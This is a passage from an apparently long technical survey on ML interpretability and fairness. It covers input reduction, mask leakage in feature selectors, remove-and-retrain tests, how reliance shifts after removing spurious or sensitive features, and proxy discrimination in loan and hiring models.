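Feng, Wallace and colleagues had already found a similar problem with text in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018). They used three tasks: answering a question about a paragraph, answering a question about a picture, and deciding whether a second sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards a first. They shortened only the question or the second sentence.

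Input reduction scores each word by a gradient estimate of how far the model's confidence would fall without it. It removes the lowest-scoring word, scores the remaining words again, and repeats this as long as the model's answer stays the same. The researchers also searched over several removal orders to find the shortest possible remnant. Often only one or two words remained. In one example, a paragraph described how Tesla spent $100,000 from John Jacob Astor. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model still gave the correct answer, with its confidence up from 0.78 to 0.91.

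People did much worse on most of the shortened versions, as the next table shows. The model's answers were the same in both columns by design.

| Task | People, full text | People, shortened text |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a paragraph (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Question about a picture | 76.1% | 40.6% |
| Sentence pair: follows | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| Sentence pair: contradicts | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Sentence pair: neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |

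Feng and colleagues included a comparison with random removal, which the image experiment lacked. They showed people the original text with two shortened versions, one from input reduction and one with random words removed. People preferred the version from input reduction 42% to 62% of the time, depending on the task, so the words kept by attribution score looked hardly more sensible than words kept at random.

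In one example, a paragraph said where two football teams had practised, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The word "Broncos" had the lowest score, so pruning removed it first. Without it, a person cannot tell which team the question is about, but the model kept giving the right answer with a confidence of about 0.9. Feng and colleagues blame the model's overconfidence, because its training had not taught it to give uncertain answers to fragments. When they trained it further to do so, its accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same, and the average number of words left in questions about paragraphs rose from 2.3 to 5.0.

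The text models behind these findings date from 2017, and the main image networks from 2014 to 2016. Carter and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a more recent design, and published one example in which the surviving pixels looked similarly meaningless. One example is too few to show how common the problem is in newer models.

### When the mask carries the answer

People may fail to find the evidence in the surviving values because those values don't contain it. In case-by-case pruning, the mask varies between cases, and a retrained model may learn to predict the answer based on which inputs remain, which is called mask leakage.

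*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case in systems made of two networks trained together. A selector network receives the whole input and chooses which parts to keep, and a predictor network makes the prediction from those parts alone. Training rewards accuracy and limits how many inputs the selector keeps. One such system, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image.

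The selector can classify the digit from the full image and encode the answer in the position of the one pixel it keeps, such as pixel 1 for a zero and pixel 2 for a one. The predictor then only has to learn which position stands for which digit, even though the brightness of one pixel is not enough to distinguish ten digits. Jethani and colleagues prove that this strategy is optimal for some of these systems. If the full input determines the class, there are at least as many inputs as classes, and training penalises every input kept, then the optimal selector keeps at most one input per case.

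The values a selector keeps can be useless for predicting the class, as an invented example with two pixels shows. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random. The class is "same" if the pixels match and "different" if they don't. The selector keeps the left pixel when they match and the right pixel when they differ, and replaces the other pixel with grey.

| Original pixels | Class | Pixel kept | Image after pruning |
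|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Same | Left | 0, grey |
| 1, 1 | Same | Left | 1, grey |
| 0, 1 | Different | Right | grey, 1 |
| 1, 0 | Different | Right | grey, 0 |

In both classes, the kept value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it gives no information about the class. A model retrained on the pruned images can still classify every image correctly by checking which side is grey.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives an identity that separates the two sources of information. In it, C is the class, M is the mask, and x′ is the image after pruning and filling. The mutual information I(C; M) is how much learning M reduces a person's uncertainty about C. Two equally likely classes carry 1 bit of uncertainty. I(C; M | x′) is how much further M reduces the uncertainty for someone who already has x′.

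The total information that x′ and M give about C does not depend on which one a person learns first:

I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′) = I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M)

Moving one term across gives the identity:

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is all the information about the class that a retrained model can get from the pruned image. Rong and colleagues name the three terms on the right:

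- *Feature information*, I(C; x′ | M), is what the kept values add once the mask is known.
- *Mask information*, I(C; M), is what the mask gives on its own.
- The *mitigator*, I(C; M | x′), is the part of the mask's information that the pruned image does not reveal.

In the two-pixel example, feature information is 0 bits and mask information is 1 bit. The mitigator is 0 because anyone can read the mask from the grey pixel. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough to identify the class every time. If a random 0 or 1 fills the gap instead, all four combinations of pixels are equally likely in both classes, so the model can do no better than chance. The mask still determines the class, but no one can read the mask from the image, so the mitigator rises to 1 and the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

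If a developer removes the same inputs in every case, the mask cannot carry information about a particular case. Leakage is therefore a concern for systems that choose inputs separately for each case, as Carter and colleagues did, but not for the usual loop that produces one fixed list of inputs.

### Remove-and-retrain tests

Rong and colleagues derived their identity to explain puzzling results from remove-and-retrain (ROAR), Hooker and colleagues' test of attribution methods. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, fills the gaps with the average colour, and trains a new network. If the removed pixels were the informative ones, the new network should do badly.

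ROAR retrains the network because networks do badly on images with missing pixels if they have never seen any. With a random 90% of pixels removed, Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet network scored 0.5% without retraining and 63.5% with it. In ROAR's tests, three popular methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than random scores at finding the informative pixels.

Mask leakage could make a good method look bad in this test. Rong and colleagues imagine a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Accurate scores would lead ROAR to remove the object, leaving a gap in the same place. The new network could use the gap to tell left from right and lose no accuracy.

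In a test for leakage on CIFAR-10, a network trained only on masks from one version of integrated gradients, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy. A network trained on full images reached 85%. Nobody had trained these attribution methods to encode the class in their masks, so substantial leakage can happen by accident.

Rong and colleagues' correction, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each gap with a weighted average of the eight neighbouring pixels plus a little noise. The four nearest neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If some neighbours are also missing, the method solves for all the missing values together. The filled pixels are much harder to spot, which raises the mitigator. ROAD also made the test more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and once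 by removing the lowest-scoring first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when a fixed colour filled the gaps and 0.61 with ROAD. With ROAD, retraining changed the rankings so little that they dropped it, which cut the computing time by about 99%.

Later researchers have found other faults in both tests. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) reports that blurring the attribution scores before the test improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD, even though blurring cannot add any information about the network. This is probably because blurred scores cause pixels to be removed in clumps. On a set of bird photographs, a network retrained with a random 90% of pixels removed reached 62% accuracy, compared with 5% when the missing 90% was one random rectangle. Accuracy after retraining therefore depends heavily on whether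 the surviving pixels are scattered or together, whatever their scores. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) also reports that both tests can give different results for the same data when it is described in different coordinates.

ROAR also assumes that a good attribution method finds every input that is informative about the class. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) calls this unrealistic, because a network need not use every informative input. The paper focuses on pixels with negative scores, which count as evidence against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so these pixels, some of which lie on the object itself, survive, and a new network can learn from them.

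Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels and retraining on those, much as Carter and colleagues did. With 10% of pixels kept, integrated gradients did better than two simpler methods on three small datasets, as expected from theory. In a faster version tested on ImageNet, which retrains only the network's last layer, integrated gradients worked well on an older network but were barely better than random on Swin-T, a transformer. These experiments extend the keep-and-retrain design to a newer kind of network, but they measure accuracy, not whether people can read the pixels. They also replace the removed pixels with a fixed value, so a retrained model can still detect the mask.

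### Switch features

Leakage can also hide one important input while the others stay visible. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) study what they call switch features, whose values matter only for which side of a threshold they fall on. Their example is a model in which a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea at 20°C or above. The temperature matters every day because it determines which drinks' sales affect profit.

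Suppose a selector and predictor train together, and the system replaces every removed input with 0. The selector can keep the temperature on cold days and remove it on warm ones. The predictor learns that a 0 means warm, so accuracy doesn't fall. A person reading the kept inputs would conclude that temperature didn't matter on warm days.

Ellinson and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which one input, the switch, determined which of two formulas applied, each half the time. Their theory predicts that a leaky system can drop the switch in half the cases. INVASE, an earlier selector system, kept it in about 51% of cases, and L2X kept it in about 58%. INVASE found nearly all the other important inputs, so almost all of its misses were of the switch.

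Their own system replaces removed inputs with random values drawn from the data, like the random pixel in the two-pixel example. It kept the switch at a median rate of 100%. Jethani and colleagues' alternative, REAL-X, kept it every time. REAL-X trains the predictor first, on inputs with random parts missing, so the predictor cannot learn the selector's code.

The same problem could arise in lending. Suppose a bank's model applies different criteria to applicants under and over 30, and the bank shows its loan officers only the inputs that a selector kept. A leaky selector could keep age for the younger applicants and drop it for the older ones. The officers would then see no sign that age had affected the decision on an older applicant, even though the model had used age to choose its criteria.

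### How much of the 5% result leakage could explain

Carter and colleagues' experiment met the conditions for mask leakage. Backward selection uses the whole image to decide which pixels to keep, and the removed pixels all have the same value, so a new network can usually tell which are missing. A mask that keeps 51 of 1,024 pixels could carry more than 280 bits of information, while identifying one of ten classes takes fewer than four.

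Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) prove in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* that, to avoid leakage, the probability of keeping a particular set of inputs must depend only on the values in that set, not on the label or any value the selector removes. In the two-pixel example, the selector breaks this condition because it needs the right pixel to decide whether to keep the left one. Backward selection appears to break it too, since changing a pixel that it later removes can change which others survive. The condition does not measure how much information leaks.

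As a precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels by the class the network predicted, never by the true label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that scores computed for the true label can make a pruned input more informative about that label than the full input was. Scores computed for the predicted class cannot do this on average, but they can still leak the prediction. If the original network mistakes a cat for a dog, backward selection keeps the pixels that best support "dog". A new network that learns to recover the original network's predictions will be about as accurate as the original.

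The results for different network designs fit this account closely. Carter and colleagues selected pixels with one design and trained another design on them.

| Network that selected the pixels | Its accuracy on them | Network trained on them | New network's accuracy | New network's usual accuracy on full images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | ResNet20 | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | VGG16 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
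| ResNet20 | 92.5% | ResNet18 | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | VGG16 | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | ResNet20 | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | ResNet18 | 92.6% | 95.2% |

In all six cases, the new network's accuracy is within about 1.2 points of that of the network that selected the pixels. ResNet20 did better with 51 pixels chosen by ResNet18 than it normally does with all 1,024. ResNet18 classifies images better, and its choice of pixels probably passed some of that advantage on to ResNet20. This doesn't contradict the 2023 proof, because the proof compares pruned inputs with the best possible use of the full input, and ResNet20 falls short of that.

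Carter and colleagues instead argue that the pixels contain valid signals from the images, not peculiarities of one network, because one design's pixels could train another. But a mask code would pass the same test, since any design can learn a code during retraining. The poor results without retraining, at 26% to 29%, fit both explanations, because the other networks may rely on different patterns or may not have learned the code.

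The ImageNet results also suggest that the selected pixels mainly convey the original network's best guess. Inception v3 chose the right class more often with selected pixels than with random ones (71.4% against 64.5%), but the right class was among its top five guesses slightly less often (83.7% against 85.4%). If the selected pixels were generally more informative about the image, both figures should have risen. The pattern was weaker for ResNet50, where selection added 10 points to top-one accuracy and 1.4 to top-five accuracy.

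Leakage during retraining cannot explain all of these results. The original networks classified the selected pixels correctly without training on masked images, so they could not have learned to infer the class from the mask. Other networks that had not been retrained also scored well above 10% on the selected pixels, compared with 10% on random pixels. A random mask carries no information about the class, so the 50% accuracy that ResNet20 reached after retraining on random pixels must come from the pixels' values.

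The gap between that 50% and the 92.5% for selected pixels remains in dispute. Much of it probably arises because the selection passes on the original network's prediction. The published results do not show how much of that prediction the new network gets from the pixels' values and how much from their positions. Positions plausibly contribute a lot, since masks alone gave almost 80% accuracy on the same dataset, although Rong and colleagues made those masks with a different method.

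An experiment that needs fairly little compute would help to settle this. Carter and colleagues have already trained networks on random pixels, whose positions give no clue to the class, and reported the networks' accuracy on other random pixels and on full images. Running the same networks on the selected pixels would show how much a network can get from the pixel values without having learned a code. EVAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' check for leakage, likewise uses a model trained on randomly masked inputs. Training a network on Carter and colleagues' masks alone would show how much it can get from the positions.

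The same objection does not apply to Feng and colleagues' result, because they never retrained a model on the shortened questions. But a question reduced to the word "did" is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's behaviour on it may reveal little about how it handles normal questions.

### What an auditor can recover from the kept values

Even if the surviving values contain the information the model used to reach its answer, an auditor who has only those values may be unable to interpret them. Automatic methods could still help, such as training a second model on the values to test whether they predict an applicant's sex.

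If the mask carries the answer, no amount of studying the kept values will reveal the reason for a decision. In the two-pixel example, an auditor with a list of kept values and their classes would find no relationship between them and might conclude that the model was guessing. The auditor would also need the mask, and probably the original inputs and the selector, because the real decision took place before pruning. Even the mask is not always enough. The people in Carter and colleagues' experiment saw the pixels in their original positions, which showed them the mask, but they had no examples from which to learn a code.

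Readable values can also mislead. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath describe a discharge summary that says a patient "denies chest pain". The chance of readmission might be 55% given the full note, but appear to be 80% if pruning removes the word "denies". The remaining words are all clear, so a doctor has no reason to suspect anything is missing. Selecting inputs by the predicted class carries a similar risk, since it can leave out evidence against the prediction.

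Developers can avoid mask leakage by designing the selector to prevent it. Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a method that starts with all inputs hidden and reveals them in stages. At each stage, the selector uses only the values already revealed to choose what to reveal next or whether to stop, and it cannot hide an input again. The choice of inputs therefore gives no information beyond the kept values. An auditor who knows which input each value belongs to has all the evidence behind the prediction, although some of it may still be hard to read.

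## Where a model's reliance goes after an input is removed

When a developer removes an input and retrains, the model makes up for the loss with whatever else predicts the label. In the loan example, dropping income shifts weight to debt payments. Suppose that average income is $1,500 lower for each extra percentage point of debt payments, and that no other remaining input carries information about income. The weight on debt payments then changes as follows:

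new weight = old weight + (weight of the removed input × its slope on the remaining input)

0.01 + (−0.01 × −1.5) = 0.025

The formula is exact for linear regression and roughly right for a model of default risk. The example applicant's debt payments are 10 points above average, so the score for debt payments rises from 0.10 to 0.25. This increase replaces 0.15 of the 0.20 that income used to contribute. A loan officer who reads the new scores will not see income listed, although 60% of the score for debt payments now reflects what those payments indicate about income.

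The shift is proportional to the weight of the removed input. Removing one low-scoring input therefore usually causes only a small shift, but repeated removals can add up. If a model relies evenly on ten copies of a signal, dropping one raises the weight on each of the others by 11%, while dropping nine raises the weight on the last one tenfold. Most experiments on substitution remove an input because people distrust it, not because its score is low, so they tend to produce larger shifts than one round of pruning would.

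### When removing a misleading input does harm

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a correlation spurious if it links the target to a feature that is irrelevant to the task as people intend it. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that removing such a feature can make a model less accurate, even in a very favourable setting.

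Khani and Liang study a setting where a few core inputs determine the target exactly. The spurious feature is a combination of these core inputs, so it adds no information. The model is an overparameterised linear regression, meaning that it has fewer training examples than inputs. Many sets of weights therefore fit the training data perfectly, and Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

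One of their examples has three core inputs and a single training example:

- The target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃.
- The spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.
- The training example has z = (1, 0, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2.

Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on the other two inputs. With s, it can fit the example with a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which lowers the sum of squared weights from 4 to 2. The table compares the two models on two new cases.

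| Core inputs | s | True target | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | −1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Removing s creates an error of 2 in the first case and halves an error of 4 in the second. If one group of people mostly resembles the first case and another group the second, removal harms the first group and helps the second. The effect on average accuracy depends on how large each group is.

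The training example contains no information about z₂ and z₃, so the model has to extrapolate. With the spurious feature, it does so correctly for z₂ and wrongly for z₃. Khani and Liang show more generally that removing the spurious feature raises the error if the feature is related to the target in the same direction in the parts of the data that training covered and the parts it did not, and if the model's weight on the feature is not too large. A developer cannot tell whether removal will raise the error from the correlation between the feature and the target, because removal can raise it even in a balanced dataset, where the two are unrelated.

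A model without s can also give exactly the same output as the model with s in every case, using weights of 2, 2 and −2 on the core inputs. An auditor who checked only whether s was on the list of inputs would conclude that its influence had gone. Retraining on the single example would not produce these weights, but Khani and Liang show that training on the predictions of the model with s for enough unlabelled cases would.

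Another example has the same target and training example, with two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. Both features equal 1 in the training example, so the model puts a weight of 2/3 on each of them and on z₁. After a developer removes s₂, the weights on z₁ and s₁ rise to 1. The model's implied effect of z₃ goes from −2 to 0, which is closer to the truth, but its implied effect of z₂ goes from −2 to −3, further from the true effect of +2. Removing one misleading input has made the model more sensitive to the other, and worse for any group whose members differ mainly in z₂.

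### Lipstick, earrings and toxic comments

Khani and Liang found similar effects in models that do not meet the assumptions of their proofs. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset to predict whether each person was wearing lipstick. One version of the network also received an input indicating whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Person is wearing | Share of people | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without it |
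|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, which many developers would accept in a pruning loop. But accuracy fell by 10.9 points for people wearing both and rose by 25.8 points for people wearing only earrings.

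The researchers also tested whether removing one spurious input increased dependence on another. They compared a network that received both hair colour and earrings as inputs with one that received only earrings. For each network, they measured the share of cases it got right whichever value they entered for earrings. This share was 15.4 points below ordinary accuracy for the network with both inputs and 16.8 points below for the network without hair colour, so dependence on earrings rose only slightly.

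In the toxic-comment experiment, Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", with a placeholder and trained a logistic regression on the remaining words to recognise abusive Wikipedia comments. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, but the model treated the identity groups much more alike. The largest difference between groups in the share of toxic comments caught fell from 70.1 to 28.4 percentage points, and the largest difference in the share of harmless comments correctly passed fell from 20.5 to 1.8 points.

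The differences shrank, but for comments containing the word "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments while rising by 19 points on harmless ones. Some of that loss was probably unavoidable, because a comment can be abusive about one group and harmless about another, so the identity term does help predict toxicity. Some labels were also biased. For example, annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

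These experiments used only 1,000 labelled photographs and 500 labelled comments. In another experiment, on pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the spurious input shrank as the researchers added training examples. A bank with millions of loan records and ten inputs may see much less of this effect, although it would still see the simple shift in reliance from income to debt payments.

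### Two shortcuts that offset each other

Removing a shortcut can also break correct predictions without increasing the weight on any other input. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives a simple rule for this. The model in the theory is linear and uses one core feature, which should decide the answer, and several shortcuts. Each has a strength. In one version of the theory, this is the log-odds that the feature agrees with the label in the training data, so a strength of 2 means that it agrees 88% of the time. For a case whose core feature points to the right answer, the margin is:

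margin = core strength + strengths of shortcuts that agree with the label − strengths of shortcuts that disagree

The model classifies the case correctly if the margin is above zero. A developer can neutralise a shortcut by randomising it in the training data, for example by giving every photograph a random background. A neutralised shortcut is no longer part of the sum.

Suppose the core has strength 1 and the two shortcuts have strengths 2 and 1.5. A shortcut is reversed when it disagrees with the label. The table gives the margin for every combination.

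| Reversed shortcuts | Neither neutralised | Second neutralised | First neutralised | Both neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| First only | 0.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Second only | 1.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both | −2.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |

When only the first shortcut is reversed, the margin is 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the model is right. After the developer neutralises the second shortcut, whose +1.5 had offset most of the first's −2, the margin is 1 − 2 = −1 and the model is wrong. Similarly, neutralising the first shortcut instead makes the model wrong when only the second is reversed.

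The worst margin improves in both columns, from −2.5 to −1 or −0.5. Alavi proves that, in general, neutralising another shortcut never lowers accuracy in the worst group, though it can lower accuracy in particular groups. In this example, accuracy in the worst group doesn't improve after neutralising one shortcut, because the model still gets cases with both shortcuts reversed wrong. Only neutralising both makes every group correct. More generally, a developer can stop neutralising shortcuts once the core is stronger than all the remaining ones combined.

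Most of the damage would not show up in average accuracy. If the strengths are log-odds, neutralising the second shortcut lowers overall accuracy from 90.9% to 88.1%, but it lowers accuracy from 100% to 0% in the group where only the first shortcut is reversed.

The weight on the first shortcut stays the same throughout, unlike in Khani and Liang's example, but its share of the total strength rises from 44% to 67% because the total is smaller. The model's reliance becomes more concentrated without any substitution between inputs. This result assumes that the shortcuts are unrelated to each other among cases with the same label. If they were correlated, the model could also shift weight from one to the other, as the loan model did with income and debt payments.

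The theory is about randomising shortcuts, whereas pruning deletes inputs. Alavi proves that a fully randomised shortcut gets a weight of exactly zero, so deleting it and retraining would lead to the same predictions. This equivalence holds only if the shortcut has its own column, the developer would have randomised it in every training case, and there is enough data for the model to learn to ignore noise. It fails if the developer randomises only half the cases, because the shortcut then keeps some weight. It also fails for most image pruning, because a background covers thousands of pixels and deleting the lowest-scoring ones leaves much of it visible.

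### Image models with several shortcuts

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) argue that real images usually contain several shortcuts and that most benchmarks test only one. To study two at once, they built UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which a network classifies the car as an urban type, such as a hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and a second object, such as a stop sign or a cow, each match the car type in 95% of training images. Both match in 90.25% and neither in 0.25%.

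Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to the test images, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested, and from 76.1% to 49.4% for a standard ResNet-50. They report that existing methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on others. Alavi later found the same effect on UrbanCars, where a method that gives extra weight to the examples a first model got wrong closed the accuracy gap for unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for unusual objects to 16.4 points.

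Alavi tested the margin rule on deep networks, which may not follow a linear theory. One experiment used photographs of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. An ordinary network reached 99.2% accuracy on similar images and 0% on its worst group. Alavi then trained networks with every combination of shortcuts neutralised. Neutralising all four raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%.

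Of 512 comparisons, 72.5% showed a statistically significant change in a group's accuracy, and 97.6% of those changes went in the direction the rule predicted. Neutralising a helpful shortcut while another remained reversed lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points. The rule also predicted that further changes would not affect groups whose reversed shortcuts had all been neutralised, but those groups lost 8.5 points. The core supported only about 73% accuracy in this experiment, so the helpful shortcuts had been correcting cases in which the network misread the animal.

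Alavi then doubled the number of shortcuts to eight and neutralised only four. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points in groups where only some of the other four were reversed. Changing one shortcut at a time rarely changed the network's answer, because the other, redundant shortcuts outweighed it. In three of five runs, a test based on changed answers detected none of the shortcuts. A test that measured how far the output moved detected all eight.

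Effects on real photographs were smaller. Alavi pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds and added a watermark to some of the images. On images where only the watermark was misleading, neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5%. On images where only the background was misleading, neutralising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background neutralised, 85.8% with the watermark neutralised, and 98.2% with both neutralised. A developer who cares about the worst group would accept these drops in accuracy. In all these tests, Alavi knew the shortcuts and could edit them exactly, which developers can seldom do.

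Without retraining, the evidence for amplification is weaker. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) kept trained UrbanCars networks fixed and replaced the part of their internal activity that corresponded to the background with an estimate of what it would be without that background. They then scored the remaining influence of the background and the object, with 1 representing the uncorrected network. After this correction, the background's score fell to 0.16 and the object's rose to 1.05. Correcting only the object lowered its score to 0.20 and raised the background's to 1.04. These increases are barely larger than the variation between runs (0.03) and may come partly from the measure. The object's score compares the corrected prediction with one made without the object but with the background still present, so it could exceed 1 even if the network relied on the object no more than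 before.

### Dropping a sensitive column

Organisations often delete columns such as sex or ethnicity to prevent discrimination. Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, explain that this can fail because, if the deleted column helped to predict the target, a retrained model uses correlated columns as proxies for it. Economists call the resulting distortion omitted-variable bias. The same shift raised the weight on debt payments in the loan example.

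Suppose a company trains a hiring model on past managers' ratings. The managers rated skill fairly, except that they took one point off every woman's rating. Half the applicants are women, and men and women are equally skilled. Having worked part-time had no effect on the ratings, but 60% of the women and 20% of the men have done so.

With sex as an input, the model learns to subtract 1 point for women and nothing for part-time work. If the company deletes sex and retrains, the model uses part-time work as a proxy for sex. Women make up 75% of the applicants who have worked part-time and 33% of the rest, so the model subtracts 0.42 points for part-time work. The average gap between men's and women's scores falls from 1 point to 0.17.

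In this example, the other inputs explain 17% of the variation in sex, and the remaining gap equals that share. If the company had many more columns and together they explained 80%, the gap would be 0.8 points. An auditor with data on applicants' sex could estimate this share, and some methods for detecting proxies are based on this estimate.

Retraining also changes scores within each group, which the average gap does not capture. The original model gave equally skilled women the same score whether or not they had worked part-time. The retrained model scores those who have worked part-time 0.42 points lower, and it penalises men who have worked part-time as well. Ghili and colleagues treat such changes within a group as a sign of what they call latent discrimination. Under their definition, a fair model must not separate or reorder two people in the same group unless the most accurate unrestricted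 model would do the same.

They propose training the model with the sensitive column and then entering the same value for everyone when the model is in use. In the hiring example, the gap disappears, and the weight on part-time work stays at zero because part-time work became a proxy only when the company retrained without the column. For models such as logistic regression, in which the sensitive column's effect is separate from that of the other inputs, they prove that this approach, with a suitable acceptance cut-off, gives the most accurate decisions that meet their definition. However, the company has to collect the sensitive data, and any difference between the groups in the other inputs still affects the decisions.

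Deleting a sensitive column narrowed the gap in the hiring example, but deletion can also widen a gap. In the earlier example of noise cancellation, deleting the sensitive input raised its correlation with the model's output from 0 to 0.71. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove that whether deleting a feature raises or lowers unfairness depends on the other inputs. They measure unfairness as the average of two differences between groups, one in the rate of wrongful refusals and the other in the rate of wrongful approvals. For almost any feature that several people share and that does not reveal a person's group or label, they show that there are data in which deleting it raises the unfairness of the most accurate model when the model has one set of other inputs and lowers it when the model has another.

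An invented example with eight equally common kinds of loan applicant shows how this can happen. Car ownership is unrelated to both group and repayment. The bank also has a customer code, G or H, for each applicant.

| Group | Repays | Owns a car | Code G | Code H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| A | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| A | No | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| A | No | No | 3 | 1 |
| B | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
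| B | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| B | No | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| B | No | No | 1 | 2 |

With code G and car ownership, a model can classify everyone correctly, so unfairness is 0. Without car ownership, the best it can do is approve codes 1 and 2. It then wrongly approves the last kind of applicant, who belongs to group B, and unfairness rises to 0.25.

With code H, removing car ownership has the opposite effect. With car ownership as an input, the model refuses the group A applicants with code 1 who will not repay, but it still wrongly approves the group B applicants in the last row, so unfairness is 0.25. Without car ownership, the model makes one kind of mistake in each group, and unfairness falls to 0.

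The theorem does not establish how often each outcome occurs in practice, and it assumes a decision-maker who wants only accuracy. Lechner and colleagues prove that deleting an input can never increase the maximum unfairness achievable by a decision-maker who is trying to discriminate. A regulator who fears deliberate discrimination therefore has a stronger reason to require deletion than one worried about careless modelling.

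### Harder to read, or only different?

None of these experiments measured whether people found the replacement inputs harder to read. In most of them, the researchers had chosen or built the shortcuts, so the replacements were things anyone can recognise, like earrings, backgrounds and watermarks. Accidental shortcuts are often recognisable too. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives examples such as hospital identifiers in medical images and production speed in a model of sheet-metal quality.

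Khani and Liang's weights depend on how inputs vary together, and Alavi's margins depend on how often shortcuts agree with the label. Neither theory includes a term for whether a person understands an input, so neither predicts whether reliance will shift to readable or unreadable substitutes. If half of the close substitutes for a deleted input are readable, the mathematics gives no reason to expect the model to rely more on the unreadable half.

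Neural networks tend to rely on features that are easier to learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They gave networks one feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and another that did so 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude. The networks relied on the less reliable feature more than an optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, and deeper networks showed more.

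The cues most available to a network are sometimes not the ones people notice. Hermann and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mainly by texture, while people use shape. A network that loses one cue may therefore come to rely on another that people would overlook. But the more available cue can also be obvious. In one experiment, a network had to use the colours of a circle and a square, and it relied too heavily on whichever shape was larger. Measuring availability in advance will not always identify the likely replacement. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that such a measure can miss a shortcut that a network learns later than others.

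Developers' own choices may do more to make the replacement inputs hard to recognise. People object to inputs they recognise, such as sex or a time stamp on an X-ray, so developers delete those on purpose. Unlabelled codes and scattered pixels attract fewer objections and remain available as substitutes. In the CelebA experiment, for example, Khani and Liang removed a clearly labelled earrings input, but the earrings were still visible in the photographs. The network could in principle have detected them from the pixels, though Khani and Liang did not test this.

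Reliance can also spread across many inputs. Suppose a deleted input had a score of 0.5 and 50 weakly related columns take over its role equally. Each gains 0.01, which is too little for an auditor to notice in a ranked list, even if every column has a clear name. Training that favours small weights encourages this spread, because 50 weights of 0.01 have a much smaller sum of squares than one weight of 0.5. Further pruning might then remove many of these columns and concentrate their role in the few that remain.

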